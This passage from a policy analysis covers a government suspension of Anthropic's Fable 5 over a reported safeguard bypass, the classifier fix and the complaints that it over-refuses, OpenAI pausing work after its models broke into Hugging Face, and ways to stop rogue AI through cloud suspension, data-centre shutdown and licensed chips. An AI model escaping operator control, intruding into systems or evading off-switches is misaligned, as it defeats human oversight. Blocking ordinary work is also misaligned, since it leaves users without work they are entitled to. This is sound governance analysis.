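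Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It said in its statement on the day of the order that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unblock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once, but that somebody probably would eventually. If that possibility were enough to justify a suspension, no highly capable model could stay on the market. The Amazon finding would have strengthened the case for suspension if it had shown that a universal jailbreak was close, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

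Another concern had little to do with Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model, and later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic says it cut the company off quickly when asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

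If unauthorised access to Mythos was the greater worry, fixing Fable 5 wouldn't have removed it. Vetting each organisation that received Mythos would have been a more direct remedy. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access during the talks about the bypass, which would have made it hard for the company to offer that remedy.

### The terms for coming back

Officials and Anthropic's technical staff met in Washington in the days after the order. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that these discussions had "yielded significant progress". He let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

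The less protected model therefore came back first. This order makes sense for a suspension over misuse, because the government could vet a short list of organisations that defend critical infrastructure but couldn't vet the public. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. The next day, Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners.

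As a technical fix, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would resist a different technique.

Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days, users were complaining that Fable 5 had become more restrictive about coding and refused basic biology questions. A classifier can catch nearly every bad request by blocking a lot of legitimate work, so a reopening condition should probably limit false alarms too. Anthropic hasn't said how much more often the new classifier wrongly blocks ordinary requests.

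According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's verdict. If the old safeguards were that strong, the test results are as much an argument against the original suspension as for restoring access.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded commitments from Anthropic to do the following, according to DW:

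- detect and address security risks proactively
- work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
- report malicious activity to the government

Anthropic said it plans to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, notify them of significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing capacity for government research.

Most of this concerns future conduct, so it couldn't have shown on 30 June that the danger had passed. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

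Anthropic had to work out the terms in private meetings, whereas the carbon registries in 2011 had agreed requirements to meet before reopening. Another AI company that wanted to avoid a similar order couldn't learn from the published letters how strong its safeguards needed to be.

Anthropic has proposed a scale that might help, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The June dispute was mainly about the first criterion, on which a bypass scores low if weaker models can do the same things. The companies drafting the scale sell the models it would be used to assess, so a regulator would want its own testers to do the scoring.

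### What the suspension achieved

The suspension completely cut off access to Fable 5 on Anthropic's own services. It is much less certain that it denied attackers anything they needed. Someone who wanted to find software flaws could use GPT-5.5 or download Kimi, and the US government could not recall copies of a model whose weights were already public. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware in a demonstration that same week.

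The option of switching to Kimi would have mattered less if the government feared abilities unique to Mythos, since Kimi couldn't provide them. But the reported bypass hadn't unlocked those abilities, and Mythos 5 was already available only to vetted partners.

People defending computer systems lost access at the same time. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that an order intended to stop attackers hurt defenders instead. Defenders could also use substitutes, so the harm depends on how much better Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were than those substitutes at defensive work. The loss was probably substantial for Glasswing partners using Mythos 5, since Anthropic says no other model was as good at finding flaws.

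Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 had to move them to another model without warning. Spencer Fane notes that under ordinary contracts, an 18-day suspension is too long to count as a brief outage, for which customers typically get a credit, and perhaps too short to let them end the contract. The firm adds that Lutnick's letter of 30 June gave customers no direct protection, and that the government imposed and lifted the controls without notifying or consulting them.

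Lawfare reports that Sakana, a Japanese competitor, responded by advertising a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted independence. If many customers follow that advice, the next suspension of a hosted model will affect fewer people.

A milder measure was available in principle. Anthropic eventually fixed the problem by training a classifier to block a type of request. It could have kept Fable 5 running while it did so and refused a much wider range of programming requests, though this would have annoyed customers for two weeks. The administration's best reply is that it asked for a fix before it imposed the controls and that Anthropic played down the problem. But 90 minutes was probably too little time to build and test a new safeguard, so in practice Anthropic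 could only withdraw the model.

### When the company stops itself

In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face. Closing accounts or withdrawing a product would not have addressed the cause, so in August and September OpenAI paused some of its own work, including internal work on its Astra model.

The June order would have been a poor tool for that problem. It restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models but didn't forbid the company's American staff from running them. If the danger is that a model may act outside its operator's control during testing, the operator has to stop the test, whatever the nationality of the person running it.

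OpenAI could pause quickly because it needed no government order and knew which of its own programs were running. It could also keep its existing products available to customers. The weakness of such a pause is that the company decides how much to stop and when to resume. Anthropic had to satisfy the Commerce Department before it could reopen, but a company that pauses its own work can resume without any outside check unless it publishes its conditions for resuming and lets an outsider verify them.

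## Suspending compute trading and rented compute

Someone who runs a copied model without its developer's help still needs chips, and usually rents them. A government that can't shut down a dangerous model directly might therefore try to stop chip rentals. This would be harder than stopping carbon transfers, because no central registry records who is renting which chips.

### How people buy compute

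The chips are mostly GPUs, processors that can do many calculations at once. The companies that rent them out range from "hyperscalers", giant cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, to "neoclouds", newer firms that specialise in AI chips.

A customer can rent chips by the hour with no commitment, which the industry calls "on-demand". Spare capacity is cheaper, but the provider can take it back at short notice. Cloud companies call this "spot", though it has little to do with spot trading in a market. A company that plans to train a large model usually reserves chips for months or years under a private contract. If it reserves more than it needs, it may be able to sublet the extra chips, sometimes through an online marketplace.

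Privately negotiated deals appear to carry most of the economic value in the compute business, and the parties tend not to disclose them. This is the preliminary view of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of futures markets, in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, says in an announcement from CME Group (2026) that prices "can vary dramatically across providers, regions and contract structures".

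Each compute provider knows its own customers but may not know who is subletting from them. The CFTC had to ask the public how many companies produce compute, how much of it the largest produce, and whether anyone can observe a record of the transactions. Without those answers, a government would struggle even to list the companies that should receive a stop order.

Compute, unlike an allowance, also can't be stored. The 2011 suspension kept stolen allowances in place while investigators looked for them. An hour of chip time is gone once it's used, so a suspension can prevent further theft but can't recover what the thief took.

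Unused computing time is also lost, so a wide suspension would be expensive. The CFTC cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that the AI chips installed by the end of 2025 provide between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion worth of computing a year. At that rate, stopping all of them for one day would waste between $1.2 billion and $3.6 billion worth of computing, not counting the harm to people who depended on the work.

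### Where compute futures stand

Futures on chip rental prices would give compute something closer to a public market. CME Group, which runs several large US futures exchanges, announced in May 2026 that it would launch them with Silicon Data. In August it scheduled the launch for 5 October, pending regulatory review.

One contract would cover Nvidia's H100 chip and the other its newer B200. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each is for 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month. A price change of one cent an hour changes the value of a contract by $7.30. CME planned to list contracts for 36 consecutive months, so a buyer could protect itself against price rises almost three years ahead.

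The CFTC issued its request for comment on 19 August, eight days after CME announced a start date for trading. *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the request proposed no new rules. The CFTC asked whether compute is standardised enough to support futures and whether anyone could trust the price indexes. Comments were due by 20 October, two weeks after CME had hoped to start trading.

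Larsen and colleagues quote the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, as saying that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute." But CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, according to Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*.

CME missed its date. Campbell's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME would not have approval by early October. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses by the end of that month. In mid-November, CME Group's product page, *The new currency for the AI economy*, still listed the launch as "later this year", pending review.

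*Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that two of its rivals in the United States, Nodal and Architect, were also seeking approval in November. Trading had already begun abroad. On 3 December Compute Desk (2026), which publishes chip rental indexes, announced that futures based on four of its indexes were trading on a venue regulated in Cyprus. Spheron, which sells compute, says that Architect also runs GPU futures with no expiry date on an exchange regulated in Bermuda.

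| Exchange | Index provider | Latest reported position in 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NYMEX, part of CME Group | Silicon Data | Pending review in mid-November | CME Group |
| Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) | Ornn | Plan announced in May | Larsen and colleagues |
| Nodal | Not reported | Seeking US approval in November | Srinivasan |
| Architect, United States | Not reported | Seeking US approval in November | Srinivasan |
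| Architect, Bermuda | Ornn | Trading by August | Spheron |
| PM MTF, Cyprus | Compute Desk | Trading by 3 December | Compute Desk |

### Why halting the futures stops no chip

Suppose an AI company expects to rent 100 H100s next March and worries that the price will rise. It buys 100 March futures at $2.50 an hour. If the index settles at $3, the company receives 50 cents for each of 73,000 GPU-hours, or $36,500, which offsets its higher rent. If the index settles at $2, the company pays $36,500, but its rent is lower. In both cases, it still has to find a cloud provider and rent the chips.

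The contract doesn't give anyone the right to use a chip, so if the exchange halted trading in February, every cloud customer would keep computing, and the AI company could still rent its 100 chips in March. The halt would only prevent the company from buying more protection or selling the protection it already had.

Carbon futures, by contrast, ended with the delivery of allowances. Compute futures might work more like this if exchanges found a way to deliver capacity, and Compute Desk says it is building technology to do so. Even then, a halt would affect only capacity sold through the exchange, and buyers could look for chips elsewhere.

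An exchange might still need to halt trading in compute futures for ordinary reasons, such as a disorderly price or an attempt to manipulate the index. The CFTC is worried about manipulation, and asks what would prevent a cloud provider from influencing the settlement by changing its advertised price, moving capacity to or from a marketplace that feeds the index, or timing its trades. A large provider that had bought futures could profit from doing so.

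### What happens to open positions

If the government ordered several neoclouds to stop renting out H100s, their customers would look for chips elsewhere, and the hourly price would probably jump. CME's index covers on-demand prices at neoclouds but not at hyperscalers, so it might have fewer prices to draw on just when prices were changing fastest.

Traders who had bought futures would gain. A neocloud that had sold futures to protect itself against falling prices would have to pay more margin to the clearing house. If the order applied to that neocloud, it would also have no rental income to cover its losses on the futures.

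If every provider in the index stopped, there would be no index price. The exchange could use the last price before the stop, use another company's index, wait for the market to return, or close all the contracts at a price it chose. Someone would lose under each option. For example, if the last index price was $2.50 and the few remaining private deals were at $4, settling at $2.50 would cost a buyer $1,095 a contract compared with settling at $4.

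Another index might be a poor replacement. CME's index uses on-demand prices, while Compute Desk's uses prices for reserved capacity, and the two could react very differently to a sudden shortage. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* notes that even in normal times, a hedge can fail if the index doesn't track the capacity that the customer uses. Traders who lost money when the London Metal Exchange cancelled nickel trades in 2022 sued the exchange, so a compute exchange would be wise to publish its fallback price in advance.

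A CFTC regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, already requires US exchanges to have emergency rules that let them close or transfer open positions, suspend or curtail trading, and demand special margin. CME's contracts would come under the rules of NYMEX. CME Group's *Enforcement of Rules* divides NYMEX's emergency powers between the Business Conduct Committee (Rule 402.C) and the Clearing House Risk Committee (Rule 403.B).

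The CFTC can also direct an exchange to act, for example by temporarily raising margin, once it finds that an emergency exists (7 U.S.C. § 12a(9)). The law's definition of an emergency includes an act of government that affects a commodity, so an order to suspend chip rentals could itself justify halting trading in compute futures.

A short halt at that moment would be sensible because it would give all traders time to read the order. It wouldn't undo purchases by anyone who had learned of the order in advance, and the exchange would have to search its trading records to find those. Trading in Cyprus could continue, because the CFTC's power to direct US exchanges doesn't extend to a venue there. These powers also don't let a futures regulator switch off a cloud provider's machines.

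### How a cloud provider suspends a customer

To stop the computing itself, somebody has to act on the rented machines. A cloud provider can do this without the customer's help, because it controls the hardware, the network and the login system. It would normally need to do the following:

1. Identify the account and everything connected to it. A thief may have created extra users, or opened other accounts with the same payment details.
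2. Isolate the machines by cutting their network connections while leaving the power on. They can then no longer send out data or attack anyone, but their memory survives for investigators.
3. Cut the credentials, meaning the passwords and keys that give access. Changing the password may not be enough, because someone who is already logged in can hold a temporary pass that works for hours.
4. Preserve the evidence by copying the disks, the memory and the access logs.
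5. Release the capacity. The provider wipes the machines and rents them to somebody else.

The provider has a financial reason to hurry to the last step, since it earns nothing from isolated chips. If it wipes them too early, investigators may be unable to find out what the customer was running. Losing that evidence matters more in an AI emergency than in an ordinary fraud, because investigators would want to know whether the machines held stolen weights and whether the program had copied itself elsewhere.

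Suspension needn't destroy an honest customer's work. Developers who train large models save their progress at intervals, so a customer the provider later cleared could resume from the last save if someone had kept the files. The customer would still lose the time between that save and the restart, and perhaps its place in the queue for chips.

Cloud providers see much less of what their customers are doing than the provider of a hosted model does. Anthropic, for example, can read a request to Fable 5 and block it. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer is using, how heavily the chips are being used and where the data goes. But customers generally run their own software and may encrypt their files, so training a dangerous model could look much like training a harmless one.

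### Hijacked accounts and false identities

Account theft is the simplest reason to suspend a cloud customer. Someone steals a company's login, starts as many GPUs as the account allows, and leaves the company with the bill. Microsoft sued over a similar theft of Azure OpenAI keys in 2024, but a thief with rented machines can run any model, including one without safeguards.

The provider should try to stop only the machines that the thief started. If a company normally runs ten machines in Ireland and somebody using its login starts 200 in Singapore, the provider can isolate the 200 and leave the ten running. Freezing the whole account is safer if the thief may have got into the original machines too, but it could take the victim's business offline.

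False identities call for a different response. A fraudster may open an account with a stolen payment card or in the name of an invented company. There is no honest customer to protect, so the provider can close the account. The fraudster can then open another, so earlier measures are more useful, such as checking identities and limiting new customers to a few chips until they have paid some bills.

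### Restricted buyers and Megaspeed

A hidden user is harder to catch because the customer on the contract may be a real company that pays on time. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese developer could try to use them through an intermediary in another country.

The best-known allegations are that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months on suspicion of smuggling. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

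On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. Listing is an administrative measure and doesn't require a conviction. It makes getting more chips harder for a company but doesn't switch off the chips already in its data centres.

The allegations are easier to assess if smuggling is separated from renting. Smuggling means shipping a restricted chip to China without a licence. Renting lets a Chinese developer use a chip that stays in Singapore or Malaysia, and the export rules had left a loophole for this. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce issued an interim rule on 16 November to address that loophole. Some past rentals may therefore have been lawful, and a provider that suspended the customer would have been acting on its own judgement.

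Relying on cloud providers to operate the switch also has a weakness in a case like this. An intermediary that owns the chips and rents them out is itself the cloud provider, and a company that is hiding its customers cannot be expected to suspend them. The decision then falls to the country where the data centre stands, or perhaps to whoever supplies the building and its network connection.

Nvidia has said that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. This should help against smuggling but does much less about remote rental, since someone in another country can use a chip that is in its declared location.

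### Could providers act together?

A suspended customer can try another provider, so a suspension works best if other providers can recognise the customer and refuse it too. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. The department had not adopted the rule when the administration changed a year later, so providers still relied largely on their own checks and on general export and sanctions law.

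The interim rule of November 2026 targets restricted chips in overseas data centres, a narrower problem than identifying cloud customers in general. Congress was considering a revised AI OVERWATCH Act that would go further, permanently banning both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. It was one of several chip bills that lawmakers hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. A ban on remote access would be hard to enforce unless providers knew who was using their machines.

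Checking only the customer named on the contract wouldn't be enough, because a reseller can pass every check and then sublet to someone who would fail. A useful rule would have to cover each company in the chain, at least for customers who rent a lot of chips. Applying it to every student who rents one GPU for an afternoon would be expensive and would uncover very few violations.

The CFTC has asked what money-laundering and customer-identification problems compute markets present, and what difficulties brokers would have running checks for compute futures. If these checks are introduced before similar checks on people who use the chips, regulators could know more about futures traders than about chip users.

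Providers could also warn one another. Technical details, such as the network addresses and payment details that a thief used, are the safest to share. Sharing customers' names is riskier, because a mistaken warning could shut an innocent company out of every large cloud. Rivals who agree to refuse a customer may also have to justify the agreement to competition authorities. A law that protected good-faith warnings would make providers more willing to cooperate, but it should give customers a quick way to correct mistakes.

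The industry's concentration would make a suspension somewhat easier. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell well over half of the world's cloud services by revenue, so an agreement among the three would cover a large part of the market. But their share of all cloud services is only a rough guide to their share of AI chips. CME could base its index entirely on other companies, which suggests that a customer refused by all three could still rent compute elsewhere.

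How easily the customer could switch providers depends on the size of the job. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips connected in one place, and other customers have often reserved such clusters long in advance. A developer that lost its cluster might wait months for another. Someone running a stolen model for a few users needs far fewer chips and could probably rent them the same day from a small provider abroad.

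Coordinated suspension is therefore much more promising against large training runs than against small-scale misuse, and it doesn't have to cover every customer. Suspending all rented compute would be very hard to justify while providers could still freeze just the accounts involved, because most cloud customers have nothing to do with any given emergency, and many run hospitals, banks or shops on the same providers' machines.

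## Shutting down data centres and disabling chips

When a cloud provider can't or won't suspend a dangerous customer, a government has to shut down the data centre or disable its chips. Shutting down a data centre is simple but also stops a lot of harmless work. Chips that need regular permission to run would allow a more selective shutdown, but so far they exist mainly as published designs.

### Four ways to stop a data centre

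An operator can stop a single program (a workload), stop everything one customer runs, or cut the site's network link or power. The speeds in this table are rough estimates that assume the site's staff cooperate.

| What the operator stops | Speed | Who else loses service | What may carry on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One workload | Minutes, after a search that could take days | Almost nobody | Copies that the search missed |
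| One customer | Minutes | Users of the customer's harmless programs | Accounts under another name |
| The network link | Minutes | Everyone who reaches the site from outside | The program itself, cut off from the world |
| The power | Minutes | Everyone with machines in the building | Copies at other sites |

Cutting the network link isolates the whole site, but the chips keep computing, so a training run could continue if its data is already in the building. Operators often manage their machines remotely, so they would need someone on site before cutting the link.

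Cutting all power to a data centre stops every machine in it. If a utility disconnects the site, batteries take over at once and diesel generators follow, so staff have to shut those down too. A sudden cut destroys the evidence in the machines' memory and can corrupt files that harmless programs were writing.

### Why one building may not be enough

Staff can find a data centre's main power switch from a floor plan, but a single AI program is harder to find. It may be running on hundreds of machines under an uninformative name. The customer's software may also start a new copy whenever one stops, in which case staff have to stop that software first.

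Many services also run at several sites. The financial-technology publication A-Team Insight responded to a proposed British power to shut down data centres in *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, which points out that trading firms design their systems to survive the loss of a site. Suppose a service runs at three sites, each using 60% of its capacity. If the government closes one, monitoring software detects that it has stopped responding and sends its requests to the other two, which then run at 90%. Users might notice slightly slower answers.

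An order to close a single site would therefore least disrupt the systems with the best backups, and most disrupt small customers who could afford only one site. The carbon thieves of January 2011 benefited in a similar way when Austria closed its own registry while others stayed open. A government could order every site closed at once, but it would have to know where they all were, and some might be abroad.

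Large training runs are the main exception, since a developer can't easily move one to another site.

AI agents carry out tasks using other software. If an agent has already sent 500 payment orders to a bank, switching off the model doesn't withdraw them. A-Team Insight recommends that firms keep a record of what each AI system can reach, so that they can cancel its passwords and freeze its pending tasks as well as switching off the model.

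The publication's main objection is that a shutdown could disable other people's services. Trading, settlement and risk systems may depend on the same building as the target, and authorities who can't isolate the target would have to choose between leaving it running and disabling all of them. This objection is weaker than it sounds for a single site, because a bank with working backups should survive the loss. It is much stronger for an order covering several sites, which stopping a well-replicated AI service would require. The easiest building to close would be one where a single AI company trains models, since few outsiders depend on it from hour to hour.

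### What a wider shutdown would need

Barnett and colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects the current course of AI development to end in human extinction. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI worldwide. It may overstate how urgently they need that ability, but has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard it would be to develop.

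Barnett and colleagues think that in an emergency, authorities would first have to find the hardware a rogue AI system was running on, for example by tracing its internet address. They would also have to keep the system from spreading. Cloud companies, online banks and job platforms could help by checking that each new customer is a real person. Power grids and stock markets would need their own safeguards in case the system set off a chain of failures.

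If the system runs only in data centres, they think shutting it down would be "relatively technically straightforward". If it has spread to personal computers, they aren't sure anyone could do it. They suggest researching methods such as cutting off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. Either method could easily do more harm than a moderate AI emergency.

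The same paper grades the technology for a planned halt. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and imposing restrictions at data-centre level all get the top grade, which means no technical hurdle remains. Working out which data centres need monitoring and gathering chips into a few declared sites both get a "medium". Software that monitors what chips are doing gets a "low". On these grades, governments could already restrict a data centre they know about, but they might not know about all of them.

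MIRI calls the complete set of tools, laws and institutions an "Off Switch". Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, admit that it has no detailed design yet. They ask what the smallest useful version would be (perhaps an American one), how many false alarms would be acceptable, how to keep hackers or an AI system from using the switch against everybody else, and how widely capable models could spread before the switch stopped working.

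### How a chip could need permission to run

An "off" command works only if it reaches the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send one to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. Designers therefore design chips to stop by themselves unless they keep receiving new licences.

A licence is a small file that a regulator signs with a secret "private key". The chip holds the matching "public key", which can check a signature but can't create one. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that a manufacturer could add by updating firmware, the basic software that controls a chip:

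1. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware has the manufacturer's signature and isn't an older version without the licence check.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence that names that particular chip, has the regulator's signature, and has a higher number than any licence it has used before.
3. It permanently records the number, so that the owner can't use the licence twice, and adds the licence's allowance to a meter.
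4. The meter counts down while the chip works.
5. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

The sample licence in the paper allows 10^15 clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. On a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, that would last just under seven days. Because a licence runs down only while the chip is running, an owner could save up licences and run the chips after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before sending more.

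Other designs vary the limit or the penalty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes setting the allowance so that a very large training run couldn't finish without a renewal. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip whose licence has expired may slow down instead of stopping. If a regulator made a mistake, slowing a chip would do less harm than stopping it, but a slowed chip could still run a small dangerous model.

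An attacker who tampers with the hardware has to get past only one firmware check to free the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design instead builds thousands of tiny "security blocks" into the chip. Each block produces a random number, and the regulator has to sign a licence for that exact number. Each block also controls a small but essential function, such as part of the chip's addition or data routing, and stops performing it when the licensed allowance runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

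Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of a chip like Nvidia's H100. Licences also become harder to stockpile, because each one is valid for only one request and the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. Petrie aims to stop a secret, privately funded project with about a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Stopping a national government that physically possesses the chips is a more ambitious goal.

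### How long a licence should last

Suppose each licence lasts 30 days, the chips run constantly, and their renewal dates are spread evenly over the month. If the regulator stops renewing licences today, one chip in 30 stops each day. Half have stopped after 15 days, and all have stopped after 30.

Shorter licences allow a faster shutdown, but they make a breakdown at the regulator more dangerous. This table assumes that each chip renews its licence only when the old one runs out.

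| Licence length | Half the chips stop after | The last chip stops after | Share of chips that a one-day outage at the regulator would stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 3% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 14% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 100% |

Renewing licences early would protect every chip from an outage for a time, but it would delay a deliberate stop by just as long. No licence length avoids this, because a chip cannot distinguish a refusal from a crashed server. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup.

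The firmware version may not allow short licences on existing chips. Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of the permanent memory that records used licences. If a chip has 100 spare bits, uses one for each licence and works for five years, its licences have to last 18 days on average. The chip could avoid this limit by requesting fresh permission each time it started, but this would make the system more complicated.

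None of these licences is fast enough to be the first response to an emergency. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours of the government's letter, but even with one-day licences, half the chips would still be running after 12 hours. Withholding licences makes more sense against a slower problem, such as a shipment of smuggled chips. Each licence is for a particular chip, so the regulator can also refuse to renew that chip's licence alone.

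### The case against an off-switch in every chip

In August 2025, Nvidia said in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no kill switches or back doors (hidden ways in) and shouldn't have any. The company argues that any built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. It also lists machines that use its processors, including hospital scanners and air-traffic radar.

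Nvidia compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted people's messages but gave the government a way to read them, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. The comparison only partly fits, because a licence check doesn't need access to anyone's data, and the main version of Petrie's security block stores no secret that a thief could extract. An off-switch whose design is public also isn't a secret back door. The hospital example is weaker still, because the published designs are for specialised AI chips, although a hospital that rents those chips would depend on their licences.

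Nvidia's better argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Thousands of blocks remove that weakness from the chip, but every chip still depends on whoever signs the licences. Anyone who stole the private key could license any chip, and the regulator could no longer stop those chips. If somebody destroyed every copy of the key, all the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out.

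Petrie proposes storing keys in tamper-resistant devices, keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Backups guard against loss but give thieves more places to steal a key from. He also proposes requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. If each licence needs signatures from any two of three regulators, a thief needs two keys, and the chips keep working if one regulator has an outage.

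Chips already in use are another difficulty. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware update could reach them within a year, and that the H100 seemed to have the necessary security features. But owners would have to install the update, and those with something to hide have no reason to. He suggests making the update a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty.

Designing and making new hardware takes years, but once it is available, old chips lose importance fairly quickly. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip had an off-switch from a certain date, chips without one would provide half of the total after ten months and an eighth after thirty. Those chips would still be running, however, and their combined computing power could do a great deal of harm.

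Foreign buyers may refuse to depend on an American licence. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that it could track its chips and disable them remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia denied that it could, but the suspicion alone threatened its sales. Petrie replies that an off-switch might let Nvidia sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise cut off. That would appeal to a buyer with no alternative, but much less to one who can get adequate chips from a Chinese manufacturer.

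Sharing control over chip licences doesn't fully solve the problem of trust. If a foreign buyer's own government could renew licences by itself, the US government couldn't cut the buyer off, but it also couldn't stop the chips in an emergency. If both governments had to agree to each renewal, either could stop the chips, and the buyer would be as exposed to a US shutdown as before.

### Finding a chip without disabling it

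Much of the American debate is about where chips are, but a location check doesn't stop a chip from running. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes a common way to check location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. The server uses the delay to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

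Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and Kuala Lumpur is roughly 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen therefore can't answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than about 25 milliseconds. A slow network could also delay the reply from a chip that hasn't been moved, so a late reply is a reason to inspect the site but not proof of smuggling.

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave location tracking through chip hardware their lowest grade because there was no working prototype. That grade now looks too pessimistic. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100 chips, and in December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their chips. The software estimates a chip's location from communication delays, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*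 (2025).

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool. By early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly required Southeast Asian cloud companies to use it if they wanted to become official partners, although Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every user (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, Nvidia made it compulsory for some overseas cloud providers so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

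The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. By comparison, Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers alone, though none had shipped.

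Some members of Congress have sought similar controls. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he and others introduced that May, would require tracking but not a kill switch, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). It would also require the Commerce Department to study whether chips need further controls, possibly including a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

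The House Foreign Affairs Committee softened the bill in March 2026. Its version might let exporters use on-site audits or legal declarations instead of trackers (Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026)). The committee also specified that the required mechanisms must not affect how a chip functions, according to a summary by FDD Action, which supports the bill (*Action Alert* (2026)). That wording would rule out using the Act to require an off-switch.

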